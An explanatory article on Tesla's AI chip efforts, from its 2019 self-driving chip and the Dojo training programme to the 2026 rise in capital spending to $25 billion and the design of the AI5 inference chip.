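# Tesla's 2026 AI chip plan, its $25 billion budget and its purchase of an AI hardware startup

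## Tesla's chips before 2026

In April 2026 the American carmaker Tesla raised its planned capital expenditure for the year (cash spent on long-lived assets such as factories, machines and data centres) from about $20 billion to more than $25 billion. Bloomberg's *Tesla Boosts Spending Plan to $25 Billion for AI, Robot Push* (2026) put the new total at roughly three times the 2025 figure. A day later, a one-sentence disclosure came to light in Tesla's quarterly report. Tesla (2026) had agreed to pay up to $2 billion, in its own shares and share-based awards, for an AI hardware company that it did not name. Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) quietly discloses $2 billion AI hardware company acquisition* (2026) noted that Tesla had left the deal out of both its shareholder letter and its earnings call. The purchase needs explaining because Tesla already designed its own AI chips, and only eight months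 earlier it had shut down its effort to build bigger ones for data centres.

### Training and inference

The software that steers a Tesla is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training means finding good weights. Computers in a data centre run example video through the network, measure how far its output is from the right answer, adjust each weight slightly to shrink the error, and repeat this a great many times. Inference uses the finished network, with its weights fixed, to turn camera images into a plan for the next moments of driving.

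A carmaker has to do both training and inference. Inference happens inside the car, because a car cannot wait for a distant data centre before it brakes, and the chip draws on the same battery as the motor. Training happens in a building with its own power supply, where a one-second delay does no harm. Electrek's *Elon Musk confirms he killed Tesla Dojo, but his reason raises eyebrows* (2025) explains that training requires high numerical precision, while inference requires a fast response and a lot of computation per watt. Training needs the precision because it changes the network's weights in tiny steps that a coarse number format would round away, whereas a finished network tolerates coarser numbers.

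The two jobs also differ in scale. A car carries one small computer, while a large training run uses thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, so the links between the chips matter almost as much as the chips. One design could still be used for both jobs, and by 2025 the central question in Tesla's chip strategy was whether that would be good enough.

### From design to car

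Most companies that design chips hire a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make them. There are few foundries. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) held 67.6% of the world foundry market in early 2025 and Samsung held 7.7%, according to figures in TTNews' *Samsung to Make Tesla AI Chips in $16.5 Billion Deal* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

Tesla's first inference chip is a good example of the process because the company later gave dates for every step. WikiChip's *FSD Chip* records that Tesla began planning it in 2016, when by its own account it could find nothing on the market that suited self-driving. (FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for its driver-assistance software.) The schedule appears in Perspectives' *Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC*, notes by the data-centre engineer James Hamilton on a 2019 Tesla presentation.

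| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | Tesla hires the chip designer Pete Bannon |
| August 2017 | Design finished and sent to Samsung |
| December 2017 | First chips come back |
| April 2018 | Revised version completed |
| July 2018 | Production version passes qualification |
| December 2018 | Full driving software runs on it |
| March 2019 | First customer cars ship with it |

In the design phase, engineers choose what the chip will contain, describe and simulate its circuits, and turn the description into a physical layout. They then send the layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. Fixing a mistake before tape-out takes engineering time, while fixing one afterward generally also means months of waiting and new masks, the stencils the foundry uses to print the circuit. Tesla's first samples took four months to arrive and, according to WikiChip, worked fully, but Tesla still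 changed the design and sent a second version for manufacture. The chip then went through qualification, a set of stress tests to an automotive standard. Although the project went well, the first customer cars with the chip came nineteen months after tape-out.

Tesla also took few risks with the project. In slides for the 2019 Hot Chips conference, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues reported that going from architecture to tape-out took only 14 months, partly because Tesla bought proven circuit blocks for everything except the neural-network accelerator. Tesla chose a 14-nanometre process, which was mature and cheap. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and its name in nanometres is now more a label than a measurement. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area and use less energy per operation, but they cost more and bring more unexpected problems.

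Tesla was also cautious about the chip's size. A foundry prints many copies of a chip on one round silicon wafer, and defects ruin some of them. The yield is the share that works. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A has none with probability e^(−AD). Tesla's chip is 2.6 square centimetres, so with an illustrative D of 0.1, 77% of copies would have no defects. For a chip two and a half times as large, the figure would be 52%. Hamilton's notes describe Tesla's chip as medium-sized and likely to yield well.

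In the kind of network Tesla's engineers had in mind, 99.7% of all operations multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, so they built a grid of 96 by 96 units that do only this. Each unit performs two operations, one multiplication and one addition, per tick of a two-gigahertz clock, so the grid's 9,216 units perform about 37 trillion operations a second. Each chip has two such grids. The multiplications use 8-bit whole numbers to save energy. The chip processes one image at a time, whereas data-centre processors usually gather inputs into batches, which raises total output but delays the first image until the last arrives. Tesla avoided batching for safety, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla's Neural Processor In The FSD Chip*.

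Two of these chips sit on one board in the car, with separate power supplies. Each works out its own plan from the same sensor data, and the car acts only if the plans agree. The whole computer draws 72 watts. Hamilton liked the design and its performance for the price, but said in the discussion under the notes that Nvidia's rival part was close enough that either would serve a carmaker well. If so, Tesla gained mainly in cost and control. Tesla's engineers put the cost at 80% of the old hardware's in their slides.

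In 2025, Tesla's cars carried AI4, the successor to the company's 2019 chip. Like that chip, it runs the driving software on board. Samsung makes AI4 on a 7-nanometre node, according to HotHardware's *Samsung Scores Massive $16.5 Billion AI Chip Deal With Elon Musk's Tesla*.

### Dojo

Tesla also wanted its own hardware for training. According to the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, the company started working on data-centre chips in about 2018, two years after work on the car chip began. The programme, called Dojo, aimed to build a supercomputer that could train the driving networks on video from Tesla's cars, and later train the networks for Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. Success would have reduced Tesla's dependence on Nvidia, its main supplier of training hardware.

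Dojo's central idea was to connect chips more closely. In an ordinary cluster, each processor sits in its own package on a circuit board, and moving data between packages takes extra time and energy. Dojo used an extreme form of advanced packaging, the general name for techniques that join several bare chips so closely that they behave like one. Tesla's training chip, the D1, had 354 small processing cores and was made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. Each "training tile" held 25 D1s in a five-by-five square on a single carrier wafer, which wired them together so that the tile acted like one processor, as Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's wafer-sized Dojo processor is in production* explains.

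A single giant chip would be very unlikely to come out flawless. A D1 measures about 6.5 square centimetres, so 25 of them in one undivided piece would cover about 160 square centimetres. At the same illustrative defect rate, the yield formula puts the chance of a flawless piece that size at about one in ten million. Designers can build in spare circuits to work around defects. Tesla instead had the D1 chips tested before they were assembled into a tile, so a bad chip could be discarded without losing the whole tile. ServeTheHome describes this sequence in its account of a 2022 Tesla talk.

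SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive* calls the wafer-scale packaging "ludicrously expensive" but argues that nothing else could carry the 8 terabytes of data a second that each D1 could move across its edges, because a normal package has too few pins and TSMC's other methods could join only a few chips. A tile also needed up to 15 kilowatts, about 200 times what the car's computer draws, and all of that power had to be delivered, then removed as heat, through a very small space. Memory was short as well, because the design attached none directly to the chips. A tile had only the 11 gigabytes built into its D1s, which was very fast but less than a single Nvidia training processor of the period carried.

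Dojo progressed slowly. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, mentioned it in public in April 2019, and in August 2020 he said the first version was about a year away because of power and cooling problems. During a 2022 test, the machine drew 2.3 megawatts and tripped a substation in San Jose. Tesla began using Dojo for production work in August 2023, when it also started up a new cluster of 10,000 Nvidia processors. That year, the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that Dojo might eventually add $500 billion to Tesla's market value. Musk was more cautious. In January 2024 he called Dojo "a long shot" that was worth trying because the possible reward was so large.

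The tile was a manufacturing achievement. Clarke reports in *Tesla's Dojo 'training tile' in production at TSMC* that TSMC presented it as the first system-on-wafer in production for data centres. But being able to make the tile in volume did not mean Tesla had a machine that trained networks more cheaply than Nvidia's, and Nvidia was still Tesla's main supplier when the programme ended.

### 2025: the Samsung contract and the end of Dojo

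On 28 July 2025 Samsung announced a chipmaking contract worth 22.8 trillion won, or about $16.5 billion. In its regulatory filing, Samsung identified the customer only as a global company and gave a term from 24 July 2025 to 31 December 2033, The Korea Times reported. (HotHardware gives the start date as 26 July.) Musk then said on X that Tesla was the customer and that Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, would make AI6, an inference chip two generations beyond AI4. Samsung would continue to make AI4, and TSMC would make AI5.

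The contract averages a little under $2 billion a year. Musk called the sum "just the bare minimum" and expected actual output to be several times higher. Both that expectation and the link to AI6 are based on Musk's posts, because Samsung cited confidentiality and gave no details. The deal was important to Samsung, whose foundry business was losing money and which had delayed finishing the Taylor plant until 2026 for lack of orders. Musk also said Samsung had agreed to let Tesla help improve production there.

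On an earnings call five days before the announcement, Musk had wondered aloud whether the third generation of Dojo and the AI6 chip should be "basically the same chip". Less than two weeks after the announcement, Tesla shut Dojo down. *Tesla Disbands Dojo Team in Blow to AI Autonomous Effort* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried in full by TTNews, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that Musk had ordered the shutdown, that Bannon, who by then ran Dojo, was leaving, and that the remaining staff were moving to other computing projects. Tesla would rely more on Nvidia and AMD for computing power and on Samsung for manufacturing.

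About 20 of the team had already left for a new company, DensityAI. Its founders were Ganesh Venkataramanan, a former head of Dojo whose name was also on the 2019 slides about the car chip, and two other former Tesla employees, Bill Chang and Ben Floering. Bloomberg described its business as chips, hardware and software for data centres that would serve robotics, AI agents and cars, a purpose close to Dojo's. People trying to identify the company Tesla bought in 2026 later mentioned DensityAI.

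Musk explained the closure on 8 August by saying that it made no sense to split Tesla's resources between two quite different chip designs when AI5, AI6 and their successors would be "excellent for inference and at least pretty good for training". A few days later he wrote that "all paths converged to AI6", which made the second-generation Dojo "an evolutionary dead end". He added that the third generation would arguably continue as a large number of AI6 chips on one board.

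Electrek did not believe Musk's explanation. Only a month earlier, he had said that Dojo 2 was good and Dojo 3 would be great. Bannon had been in charge of AI6 and the other inference chips as well as Dojo, so his departure was odd if AI6 was impressive enough to replace Dojo. Electrek concluded that the team had quit and that Musk had presented the result as a technical decision.

That goes further than the evidence. Bloomberg reported the departures and the shutdown together without saying that one caused the other, and Musk made the remark about a single chip before the news broke, so he did not invent the idea afterwards. The two accounts are also compatible. People tend to leave a programme that its chief executive has called a long shot and begun to talk of merging into another, and losing 20 of them makes it easier to close. Electrek's technical objection is stronger. Chips for cars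 and chips for data centres need different number formats and very different links to neighbouring chips, which Musk in effect conceded with the phrase "pretty good for training".

At the end of 2025, Tesla designed its own inference chips but still bought other AI chips. Its annual report for the year, *Form 10-K*, describes "in-house, custom designed inference chips" as the hardware behind its networks. It also states that drivers of customer cars must stay fully engaged, that the Robotaxi ride service launched in June ran on ordinary Model Y cars, and that Optimus was still in development. AI5 existed only as a design. Musk had said in July that the design was finished, but tape-out came only in 2026, according to *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감* (황, 2026), a report for the South Korean news site iNews24.

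For training, Tesla was expanding Cortex, its group of computing clusters at the Texas factory. Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026) reported that a second phase was to more than double the computing power there by the middle of 2026. Musk would revive the Dojo name in January 2026, but at the end of 2025 the closest Tesla had to its own training chip was AI6, an inference design to be made at a factory that Samsung had not yet finished.

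## January to April 2026: the budget rises from $20 billion to $25 billion

Tesla's capital expenditure fell from $11.34 billion in 2024 to $8.53 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the company told investors to expect more than $20 billion that year, and on 22 April it raised the forecast to more than $25 billion. Both forecasts covered the whole company, including its car and battery factories, so they don't directly show how much Tesla planned to spend on chips.

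### Capital expenditure and free cash flow

When Tesla pays for a machine, the whole price counts as capital expenditure (capex) at once. The cost reduces profit only gradually, as depreciation over the machine's working life, so a company can report profits while its cash runs down.

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in after it pays suppliers, staff and taxes, minus capex. In 2025 Tesla's operations brought in $14.75 billion and its capex was $8.53 billion, leaving free cash flow of $6.22 billion.

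Capex also lags behind construction because it counts equipment when the company pays for it, so it may be low in a quarter when Tesla is building a lot. At the end of March 2026, Tesla still owed $2.8 billion for property and equipment it had already acquired, up from $1.6 billion a year earlier, according to Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report that also disclosed the startup purchase.

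### January: more than $20 billion

Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's finance chief, gave the first forecast on an earnings call on 28 January. The forecast was almost twice what Wall Street expected, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Plots $20 Billion Splurge to Support Musk’s AI Future* (2026).

Taneja said Tesla would pay for six factories, according to the call transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). One was a lithium refinery, and another would make lithium iron phosphate (LFP) battery cells, a relatively cheap type. The other four would make the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals; the Semi, an electric lorry; the Megapack, a large battery that stores power for the electricity grid; and the Optimus robot. Tesla would also buy computers for AI training, expand its existing factories and add to its fleets of Robotaxis and robots.

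Musk presented the spending as a deliberate move away from conventional cars. Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X, its two oldest models, and use their space in the Fremont factory in California to build Optimus robots, with a long-term goal of a million a year. He also wanted Tesla to be able to keep making batteries, robots and chips if a geopolitical crisis cut off its suppliers, and Taneja said the company had "no choice" about this.

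Emmanuel Rosner, an analyst at Wolfe Research, asked which products or technologies accounted for most of the increase. Taneja went through the categories again and added that Optimus needed much more computing power for training, but he gave no dollar amounts. He said the forecast excluded solar cell manufacturing and the Terafab, the very large chip factory that Musk wanted to build because he expected a chip shortage to limit Tesla's growth within three or four years.

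### April: more than $25 billion

By the next call, on 22 April, Tesla had started on both things Taneja had excluded. He said it was already placing orders for a research chip factory in Austin, Texas, and for solar manufacturing equipment, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Tesla was also spending more on AI infrastructure to support Robotaxi and the launch of Optimus, and still paying for the six factories. Taneja called this a "very big capital investment phase" that would last a couple of years.

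Musk argued mainly that the spending would produce much higher revenue later. He listed batteries, AI software, AI training, chip design and manufacturing as areas of investment, and pointed out that most large technology companies were also raising their budgets.

Tesla's written forecasts are less specific about the change. In its annual report, Tesla (2025) attributed the $20 billion to its "AI initiatives", under which it listed data centres, production lines, company-operated fleets, and even shops and charging stations. The April quarterly report repeats the sentence but changes the figure to $25 billion. The best evidence of what the extra $5 billion was for is therefore the difference between Taneja's two spoken lists: the research factory, the solar equipment and more AI infrastructure.

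Of the three items, only the research factory had a public price. Musk expected it to cost about $3 billion, but construction was to begin only later in 2026, so part of that sum would probably be spent after 2026. The other two items must then account for at least $2 billion of the $5 billion increase, unless the original projects had also become more expensive.

The $25 billion almost certainly covered the research factory's costs for 2026 but not the full Terafab. Taneja did not repeat his January exclusion. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), the presentation for shareholders, described the research factory as the beginning of a partnership with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, to build the largest chip factory ever. When William Stein, an analyst at Truist, asked who would pay for what, Musk answered that Tesla would build the research factory and SpaceX would take on the initial phase of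 the large one. The two companies had not settled the rest, and any agreement between them needed the approval of both boards. Tesla had made no public commitment to pay for any part of the large factory, and the quarterly report gives no amount for one.

### What the money was for

The table combines what Tesla's executives said on the two calls with the progress that the company reported in April.

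| Purpose | Progress by late April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computing for AI training | Cortex 2, the second computing cluster in Texas, had begun training work |
| Research chip factory in Austin | First equipment orders placed; construction due to start during 2026 |
| Optimus | Model S and X lines in Fremont about to make way for a line designed for 1 million robots a year; site preparation in Texas for a line designed for 10 million |
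| Cybercab | Pilot production in Texas |
| Semi | Pilot production in Nevada |
| Batteries | Lithium refinery in Texas and LFP cell plant in Nevada starting up |
| Energy | Megapack factory near Houston under construction; first orders placed for solar equipment |
| Existing sites and fleets | More capacity at car factories, more charging stations and service centres, more company-owned Robotaxis |

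Tesla's executives gave no dollar figure for any of these lines on either call, apart from Musk's rough $3 billion for the whole research factory, so the share of the budget that went to chips cannot be calculated. Even if Tesla spent all $3 billion in 2026, the factory would make up at most 12% of the total. The training computers may well have cost more, since Tesla was designing Cortex 2 to have the power of more than 130,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, but the company did not disclose what it paid for them.

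Several of the projects had little to do with AI, although Tesla described them all as AI projects. Some of the money went toward easing a shortage of battery packs, which Taneja said in April was the main limit on car production. The Megapack factory also served an established market. Tesla's energy revenue grew 27% in 2025, to $12.8 billion, while its car revenue fell 10%.

### What capex leaves out

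A large part of Tesla's spending on chips is not capex, because the pay of its chip designers is a research and development expense. Tesla's total research and development expense was $1.95 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 38% more than a year earlier, and Taneja named the development of AI5 as one of the costs keeping operating expenses high. Tesla also counts the depreciation of its data centres as research and development expense, so a training computer bought as capex in 2026 will reduce its profits for years afterwards.

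Tesla accounts differently for finished chips that go into customers' cars. It buys them from a foundry and holds them in inventory like any other part, and their cost becomes part of the cost of sales when it sells the car. Most payments under the $16.5 billion Samsung contract would therefore fall outside the capex budget. The same chip would count as capex if Tesla installed it in its own data centre or in a Robotaxi that it kept. Musk said in January that Tesla was training its networks on a combination of its own AI4 chips and Nvidia hardware.

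Capex also excludes the cost of abandoning a chip project. In the second half of 2025, Tesla recorded $390 million of charges for supercomputer assets, cancelled contracts and dismissed employees, which it attributed to the "convergence of AI chip design efforts". Tesla did not name Dojo there, but the description and timing fit that programme's closure.

In January, Tesla also disclosed an agreement to invest $2 billion in xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot. Taneja said that xAI could speed up work that Tesla would otherwise have to do itself, and that Tesla's cars already used Grok. Musk suggested that Grok could one day manage large fleets of driverless cars or direct teams of robots. He also said that Tesla was "just doing what shareholders asked us to do, pretty much" (Mathews, 2026, *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI*). Click2Houston (2026) noted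 potential conflicts of interest, since Musk was on both sides of the deal.

SpaceX then acquired xAI, and when Tesla made the investment in March, it received SpaceX common stock instead of preferred shares in xAI. The stake was less than 1% of SpaceX, but Tesla concluded that accounting rules presume it has significant influence over the company. The cash flow statement lists the $2 billion separately from capex, so the investment did not reduce free cash flow.

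The purchase of the AI hardware startup involved even less cash, because Tesla agreed to pay in its own shares and share-based awards, most of them conditional. This would slightly reduce existing shareholders' stakes. The deal, worth up to $2 billion, came on top of the $25 billion budget. That would have been true even if Tesla had paid in cash, because companies report acquisitions separately from capex. Any equipment Tesla later bought to use the startup's technology would count as capex.

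### Whether Tesla could afford it

Tesla entered the spending phase with $44.74 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March. It also had $9.04 billion of debt and $5 billion of unused credit that lenders had committed to provide. Revenue in the first quarter was $22.39 billion, 16% more than a year earlier, and net income was $477 million.

Free cash flow for the quarter was $1.44 billion, whereas analysts had expected an outflow of $1.43 billion, according to investingLive's *Tesla to ramp capex to $25bn as AI push deepens* (2026). Much of the difference probably came from spending that Tesla had yet to make, since its capex for the quarter was only $2.49 billion. If it had spent $5 billion, a quarter of the January budget, free cash flow would have been about minus $1.1 billion, close to the analysts' forecast.

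The quarter's $1.44 billion surplus also excludes what Tesla paid for its stake in SpaceX. Subtracting that payment leaves a deficit of about $0.56 billion. Tesla's cash and short-term investments still grew by $0.7 billion, mainly because it borrowed $0.8 billion more than it repaid and received $0.36 billion from employees who bought shares, mostly through stock options.

Taneja warned that free cash flow would be negative for the rest of the year, and Fortune (2026) estimated a shortfall of at least $3.5 billion a quarter. Tesla had at least $22.5 billion left to spend in three quarters, or $7.5 billion a quarter, three times the first-quarter amount. Its operations had brought in an average of about $4 billion a quarter over the previous year. Fortune asked whether Tesla would borrow the difference or issue new shares.

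Tesla did not need to do either for 2026. Three such shortfalls would total about $10.5 billion, leaving it with some $34 billion. The average may be slightly high because it includes the third quarter of 2025, when American buyers rushed to use an expiring tax credit and operations brought in $6.2 billion. Without that quarter, the average is $3.4 billion and the total shortfall rises to about $12 billion, which Tesla could also cover.

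Fortune's question matters more for later years. If operations kept bringing in about $16.5 billion a year, a second year of spending $25 billion would use up another $8.5 billion, not counting any contribution to the full Terafab. In January, Taneja had said Tesla would start with its own cash. He added that banks might lend against the steady income from a Robotaxi fleet, and that chip and solar factories might need "more debt or other means". But Robotaxi income was still small, and Musk did not expect it to be "super material" in 2026.

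Tesla also told investors in both reports that its capital spending was hard to predict beyond the short term and that it might slow that spending if production grew more slowly than planned.

### Comparison with Amazon and Google

Musk's comparison with the large technology companies is more accurate for proportions than for dollar amounts. In February 2026, Amazon forecast capex of about $200 billion for the year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Tesla's $25 billion budget was about an eighth of Amazon's and a seventh of Alphabet's.

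| Company | 2026 capex forecast | 2025 revenue | Forecast as a share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | More than $25 billion | $95 billion | 26% |
| Amazon | About $200 billion | $717 billion | 28% |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $403 billion | 43–46% |

Tesla planned to invest about as heavily as Amazon relative to its size, up from capex of only 9% of revenue in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet rent out much of their computing power through large cloud businesses, so new data centres can start to earn money soon after they open. But Tesla was building its training clusters for its own products, so they would pay off only if the software made people buy more cars, rides or robots.

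### How investors reacted

In January Tesla's shares rose by about 1.8% in after-hours trading, despite a budget far above expectations. Bloomberg reported that in April they rose on the quarterly results, lost those gains after Musk and Taneja spoke about spending, and were down 3.2% by mid-morning the next day. That was a mild response to a 25% increase in the budget. Morningstar's *Tesla Earnings* (2026) kept its estimate of the stock's fair value at $400 a share.

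Supporters of the increase argued that Tesla was ahead in a market that would become very large. The technology investor Gene Munster said the spending would extend Tesla's lead in "physical AI", or AI that controls machines such as cars and robots (Sri, 2026, *Tesla Stock Heads For Another Red Day*). Musk's argument about supply also supports the increase, because if chips and batteries are going to be scarce, a company that waits until its robots sell well before it builds factories will be years late.

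Critics worried about the cost and whether Tesla would deliver. investingLive said that heavy spending and negative free cash flow made the company more dependent on keeping its long-term promises. Musk's remarks on the April call partly supported these concerns. He expected Optimus to become the biggest product ever, but said its production rate for 2026 was "literally impossible to predict" and that it probably wouldn't be useful outside Tesla until 2027.

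Tesla had the strongest case for spending more on batteries and energy storage, where it already had customers and could not make enough packs for its cars. The case was weakest for the Optimus production lines, because Tesla was preparing factories to build a combined 11 million robots a year before it had sold any. The spending on chips and training computers also depended largely on Optimus succeeding, since Musk's forecast of a chip shortage assumed that Tesla would make robots and driverless cars in very large numbers.

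## The chips Tesla planned in spring 2026: AI5, AI6 and a new Dojo

On 15 April 2026, a week before Tesla raised its budget, Musk announced on X that the company had taped out AI5, the successor to the AI4 chip in its current cars. He told investors that the team had finished early by working every weekend for six months, though this was early only relative to the latest schedule. In June 2024 Musk had promised AI5 in cars by the second half of 2025, and Electrek's *Tesla taped out AI5 chip, Musk says* (2026) put the chip nearly two years behind. Electrek also noted that car chips typically take another 12 to 18 months to get from tape-out to volume production.

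The photo Musk posted makes the date less clear. The chip in it is marked "KR 2613", which Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor* (2026) takes to mean that it was packaged in the 13th week of 2026, in late March. The foundry must have had a design before then, so Tesla may have sent an earlier version months before and finished a corrected one in April, as it did with its first car chip. Tesla told shareholders in a presentation that it completed the "final chip design" in April, which fits that explanation.

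### What is on the chip

AI5 is an inference chip. Tesla's own neural-network accelerators do most of the computing, and the chip also has general-purpose Arm processor cores, connections to memory, and PCIe blocks, which link it to other devices. Musk listed these parts on an earnings call in October 2025, according to The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

Musk was prouder of what Tesla had taken out. Tesla dropped AI4's conventional graphics processor (GPU) because, he said, the whole AI5 chip "basically is a GPU". It also removed the image signal processor, which turns a camera sensor's raw readings into a clean picture with corrected colour and brightness. Unlike a person, a neural network can learn from the raw readings. Musk did not give this reason on the call, but he had told an analyst earlier in 2025 that "direct photon counting" had solved the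 cameras' trouble with sun glare, which suggests Tesla's networks already bypass the processed picture.

Without these blocks, AI5 fits in half a reticle. The reticle limit is the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, about 8.6 square centimetres, so AI5 should measure about 4.3 square centimetres, compared with 2.6 for Tesla's 2019 chip. At the earlier illustrative defect rate of 0.1 per square centimetre, about 65% of half-reticle chips would have no defects, compared with 42% of full-reticle chips. Twice as many also fit on a wafer, so Tesla would get about three times as many defect-free chips from each wafer as it would with full-reticle chips.

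AI5 mainly calculates with whole numbers (integers). Most AI chips use floating-point numbers, which store a value as a set of digits plus an exponent that places the decimal point. Floating point covers a huge range of values, but the circuits must align the exponents before adding two numbers, which takes extra silicon and energy. Integer circuits are simpler but round more coarsely. Tesla therefore trains its networks to learn weights that still work after this rounding, according to Roadshowing's *特斯拉2025年年度股东大会* (2025), a summary of Tesla's November 2025 shareholder meeting. Musk has also said that AI5 can switch between levels of precision within one network, which would let Tesla keep higher precision for the steps that need it.

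Reports differ on AI5's memory. Musk said it would have about nine times as much as AI4, which has 16 gigabytes per chip, implying about 144 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware counted 12 memory packages in the photo and guessed that they were GDDR, a fast type common on graphics cards. But GDDR packages generally hold only two or three gigabytes each, so 12 of them would hold 36 at most. TweakTown's *Tesla AI5 AI chip taped out in partnership with Samsung and TSMC* reported up to 192 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, a type designed for phones and laptops that fits far more into each package. If Musk's figure is right, LPDDR5X is more likely.

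Tesla has not published AI5's power consumption. Musk told shareholders that it would probably draw about a third as much power as Nvidia's Blackwell, according to Republic World (2025). A Blackwell data-centre processor draws about 1,000 watts, so AI5 would draw around 330, more than four times the 72 watts of Tesla's complete 2019 car computer. That would reduce an electric car's range by about 2% at motorway speed, when the car uses perhaps 15 kilowatts, but it would matter more in a slow-moving car or a robot.

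### What Musk's ratios measure

Musk often says that AI5 is 40 times better than AI4 "by some metrics". He explained on the All-In podcast in September 2025 that the number refers to AI4's worst weakness, an operation called softmax. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla delays FSD v14, AI5 chips to be 40x better than AI4* (2025) transcribed the passage.

Softmax turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one. The chip raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

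softmax(xᵢ) = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

Softmax converts a list of scores into shares that add up to 100%, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots and now much driving software, use it constantly to set how much weight each piece of input gets. Tesla's engineers built the 2019 chip for an older type of network that consisted almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and AI4 kept the same basic grid of multipliers. AI4 has no circuit for softmax, so it needs about 40 steps to carry out the operation, while AI5 would need only a few.

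In the same interview, Musk also reached 40 by multiplying AI5's eightfold gain in raw computing power by a further factor of five for fixing AI4's various bottlenecks. Neither calculation gives the speed-up of a complete driving network. If softmax took up a fifth of AI4's time, and AI5 ran it 40 times faster and everything else eight times faster, the whole network would run about 9.5 times faster. On the October call, Musk said tenfold was the safe figure.

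| Musk's figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 8 times | Nominal computing power, AI5 against AI4 |
| 9 times | Memory capacity, AI5 against AI4 |
| About 5 times | Memory bandwidth, AI5 against AI4 |
| 10 times | Overall improvement over AI4 |
| 5 times | "Useful" computing power, one AI5 against the two AI4s in a car |
| 40 times | Particular tasks, above all softmax |
| 2 to 3 times | Performance per watt, against the best other AI chips |
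| 10 times | Performance per dollar, against the best other AI chips |

The comparison with two AI4s comes from TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip* (2026), and it agrees with the tenfold claim, since five times two chips is ten times one. But every number in the table comes from Musk, who gave most of them before Tesla had finished the design. Tesla's April presentation contains no performance figures for AI5. Months later, Tesla had still not disclosed the chip's peak computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*.

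AI4 performs about 122 trillion operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, so Musk's eightfold increase would give AI5 roughly 970 trillion. The fan site TeslaMagz lists 2,000 to 2,500 trillion without a source, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's ratio.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can fetch from its memory each second. It matters because a network's weights do not fit on the chip. AI4's accelerators have about 100 megabytes of built-in storage, while a large driving network may need several gigabytes, so the chip has to read the weights from memory every time it runs the network.

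Tesla does not publish the size of its driving network. If the network has 4 billion weights of one byte each, AI4 needs about 18 milliseconds to read them all once, based on SemiAnalysis's bandwidth figure of 224 gigabytes a second. If each piece of input requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, the time for the arithmetic grows with the number of pieces the chip handles together. The reading time stays the same, because the chip can use each weight for all the pieces after fetching it once.

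| Task | AI4: arithmetic | AI4: reading weights | AI5: arithmetic | AI5: reading weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pieces of camera images together | 33 ms | 18 ms | 4.1 ms | 3.6 ms |
| One step of written-out reasoning | 0.07 ms | 18 ms | 0.01 ms | 3.6 ms |

The AI5 columns use Musk's ratios of eight and five. All the times assume the chips run at their theoretical peak, which real chips rarely reach.

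A faster accelerator helps with camera images, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. The network produces its reasoning one piece at a time, however, with each piece depending on the last. For each piece, AI4 would spend 18 milliseconds fetching weights and less than a tenth of a millisecond using them, so an accelerator eight times as fast would save almost nothing. Twenty pieces would take about 360 milliseconds on AI4, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels ten metres. With AI5 the car would travel two metres, entirely because of the chip's higher memory bandwidth.

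Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla's driving software would soon reason about problems such as where to look for a parking space, and that the main challenge was fitting this reasoning into the car's computer.

In April 2026 Musk said that Tesla could not keep its promise of unsupervised driving for cars with Hardware 3, the computer built around the 2019 chip, because it had only an eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth. Tesla had sold Full Self-Driving to these cars' owners in the belief that the computer would one day drive without supervision. (SemiAnalysis puts the bandwidth gap at a factor of about 3.3, and Electrek gives AI4 384 gigabytes a second instead of 224, so even the figures for existing chips are uncertain.) Tesla offered the owners a discounted trade-in or a replacement computer and cameras. Musk thought the company would need small factories in major cities to do all the replacements.

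### AI5 for robots, AI4 for cars

On the April earnings call, Musk assigned AI5 to Optimus and Tesla's data centres. People had usually described it as Tesla's next self-driving chip, and a month before the call Musk had said that it would go into the Robotaxi. Tesla North's *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* (2026) reported that he expected AI4 to drive unsupervised far more safely than a person, and that he said putting AI5 into cars was not a "pressing issue".

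Delay explains only part of the change. Tesla had already decided to launch the Cybercab with AI4 because it wanted several hundred thousand finished AI5 boards in stock before switching a production line, and it did not expect to have them until mid-2027. But Tesla also planned an improved AI4 for about the same date, and it would have had little reason to ask Samsung for another version of the old chip if it had wanted AI5 in its cars as soon as possible.

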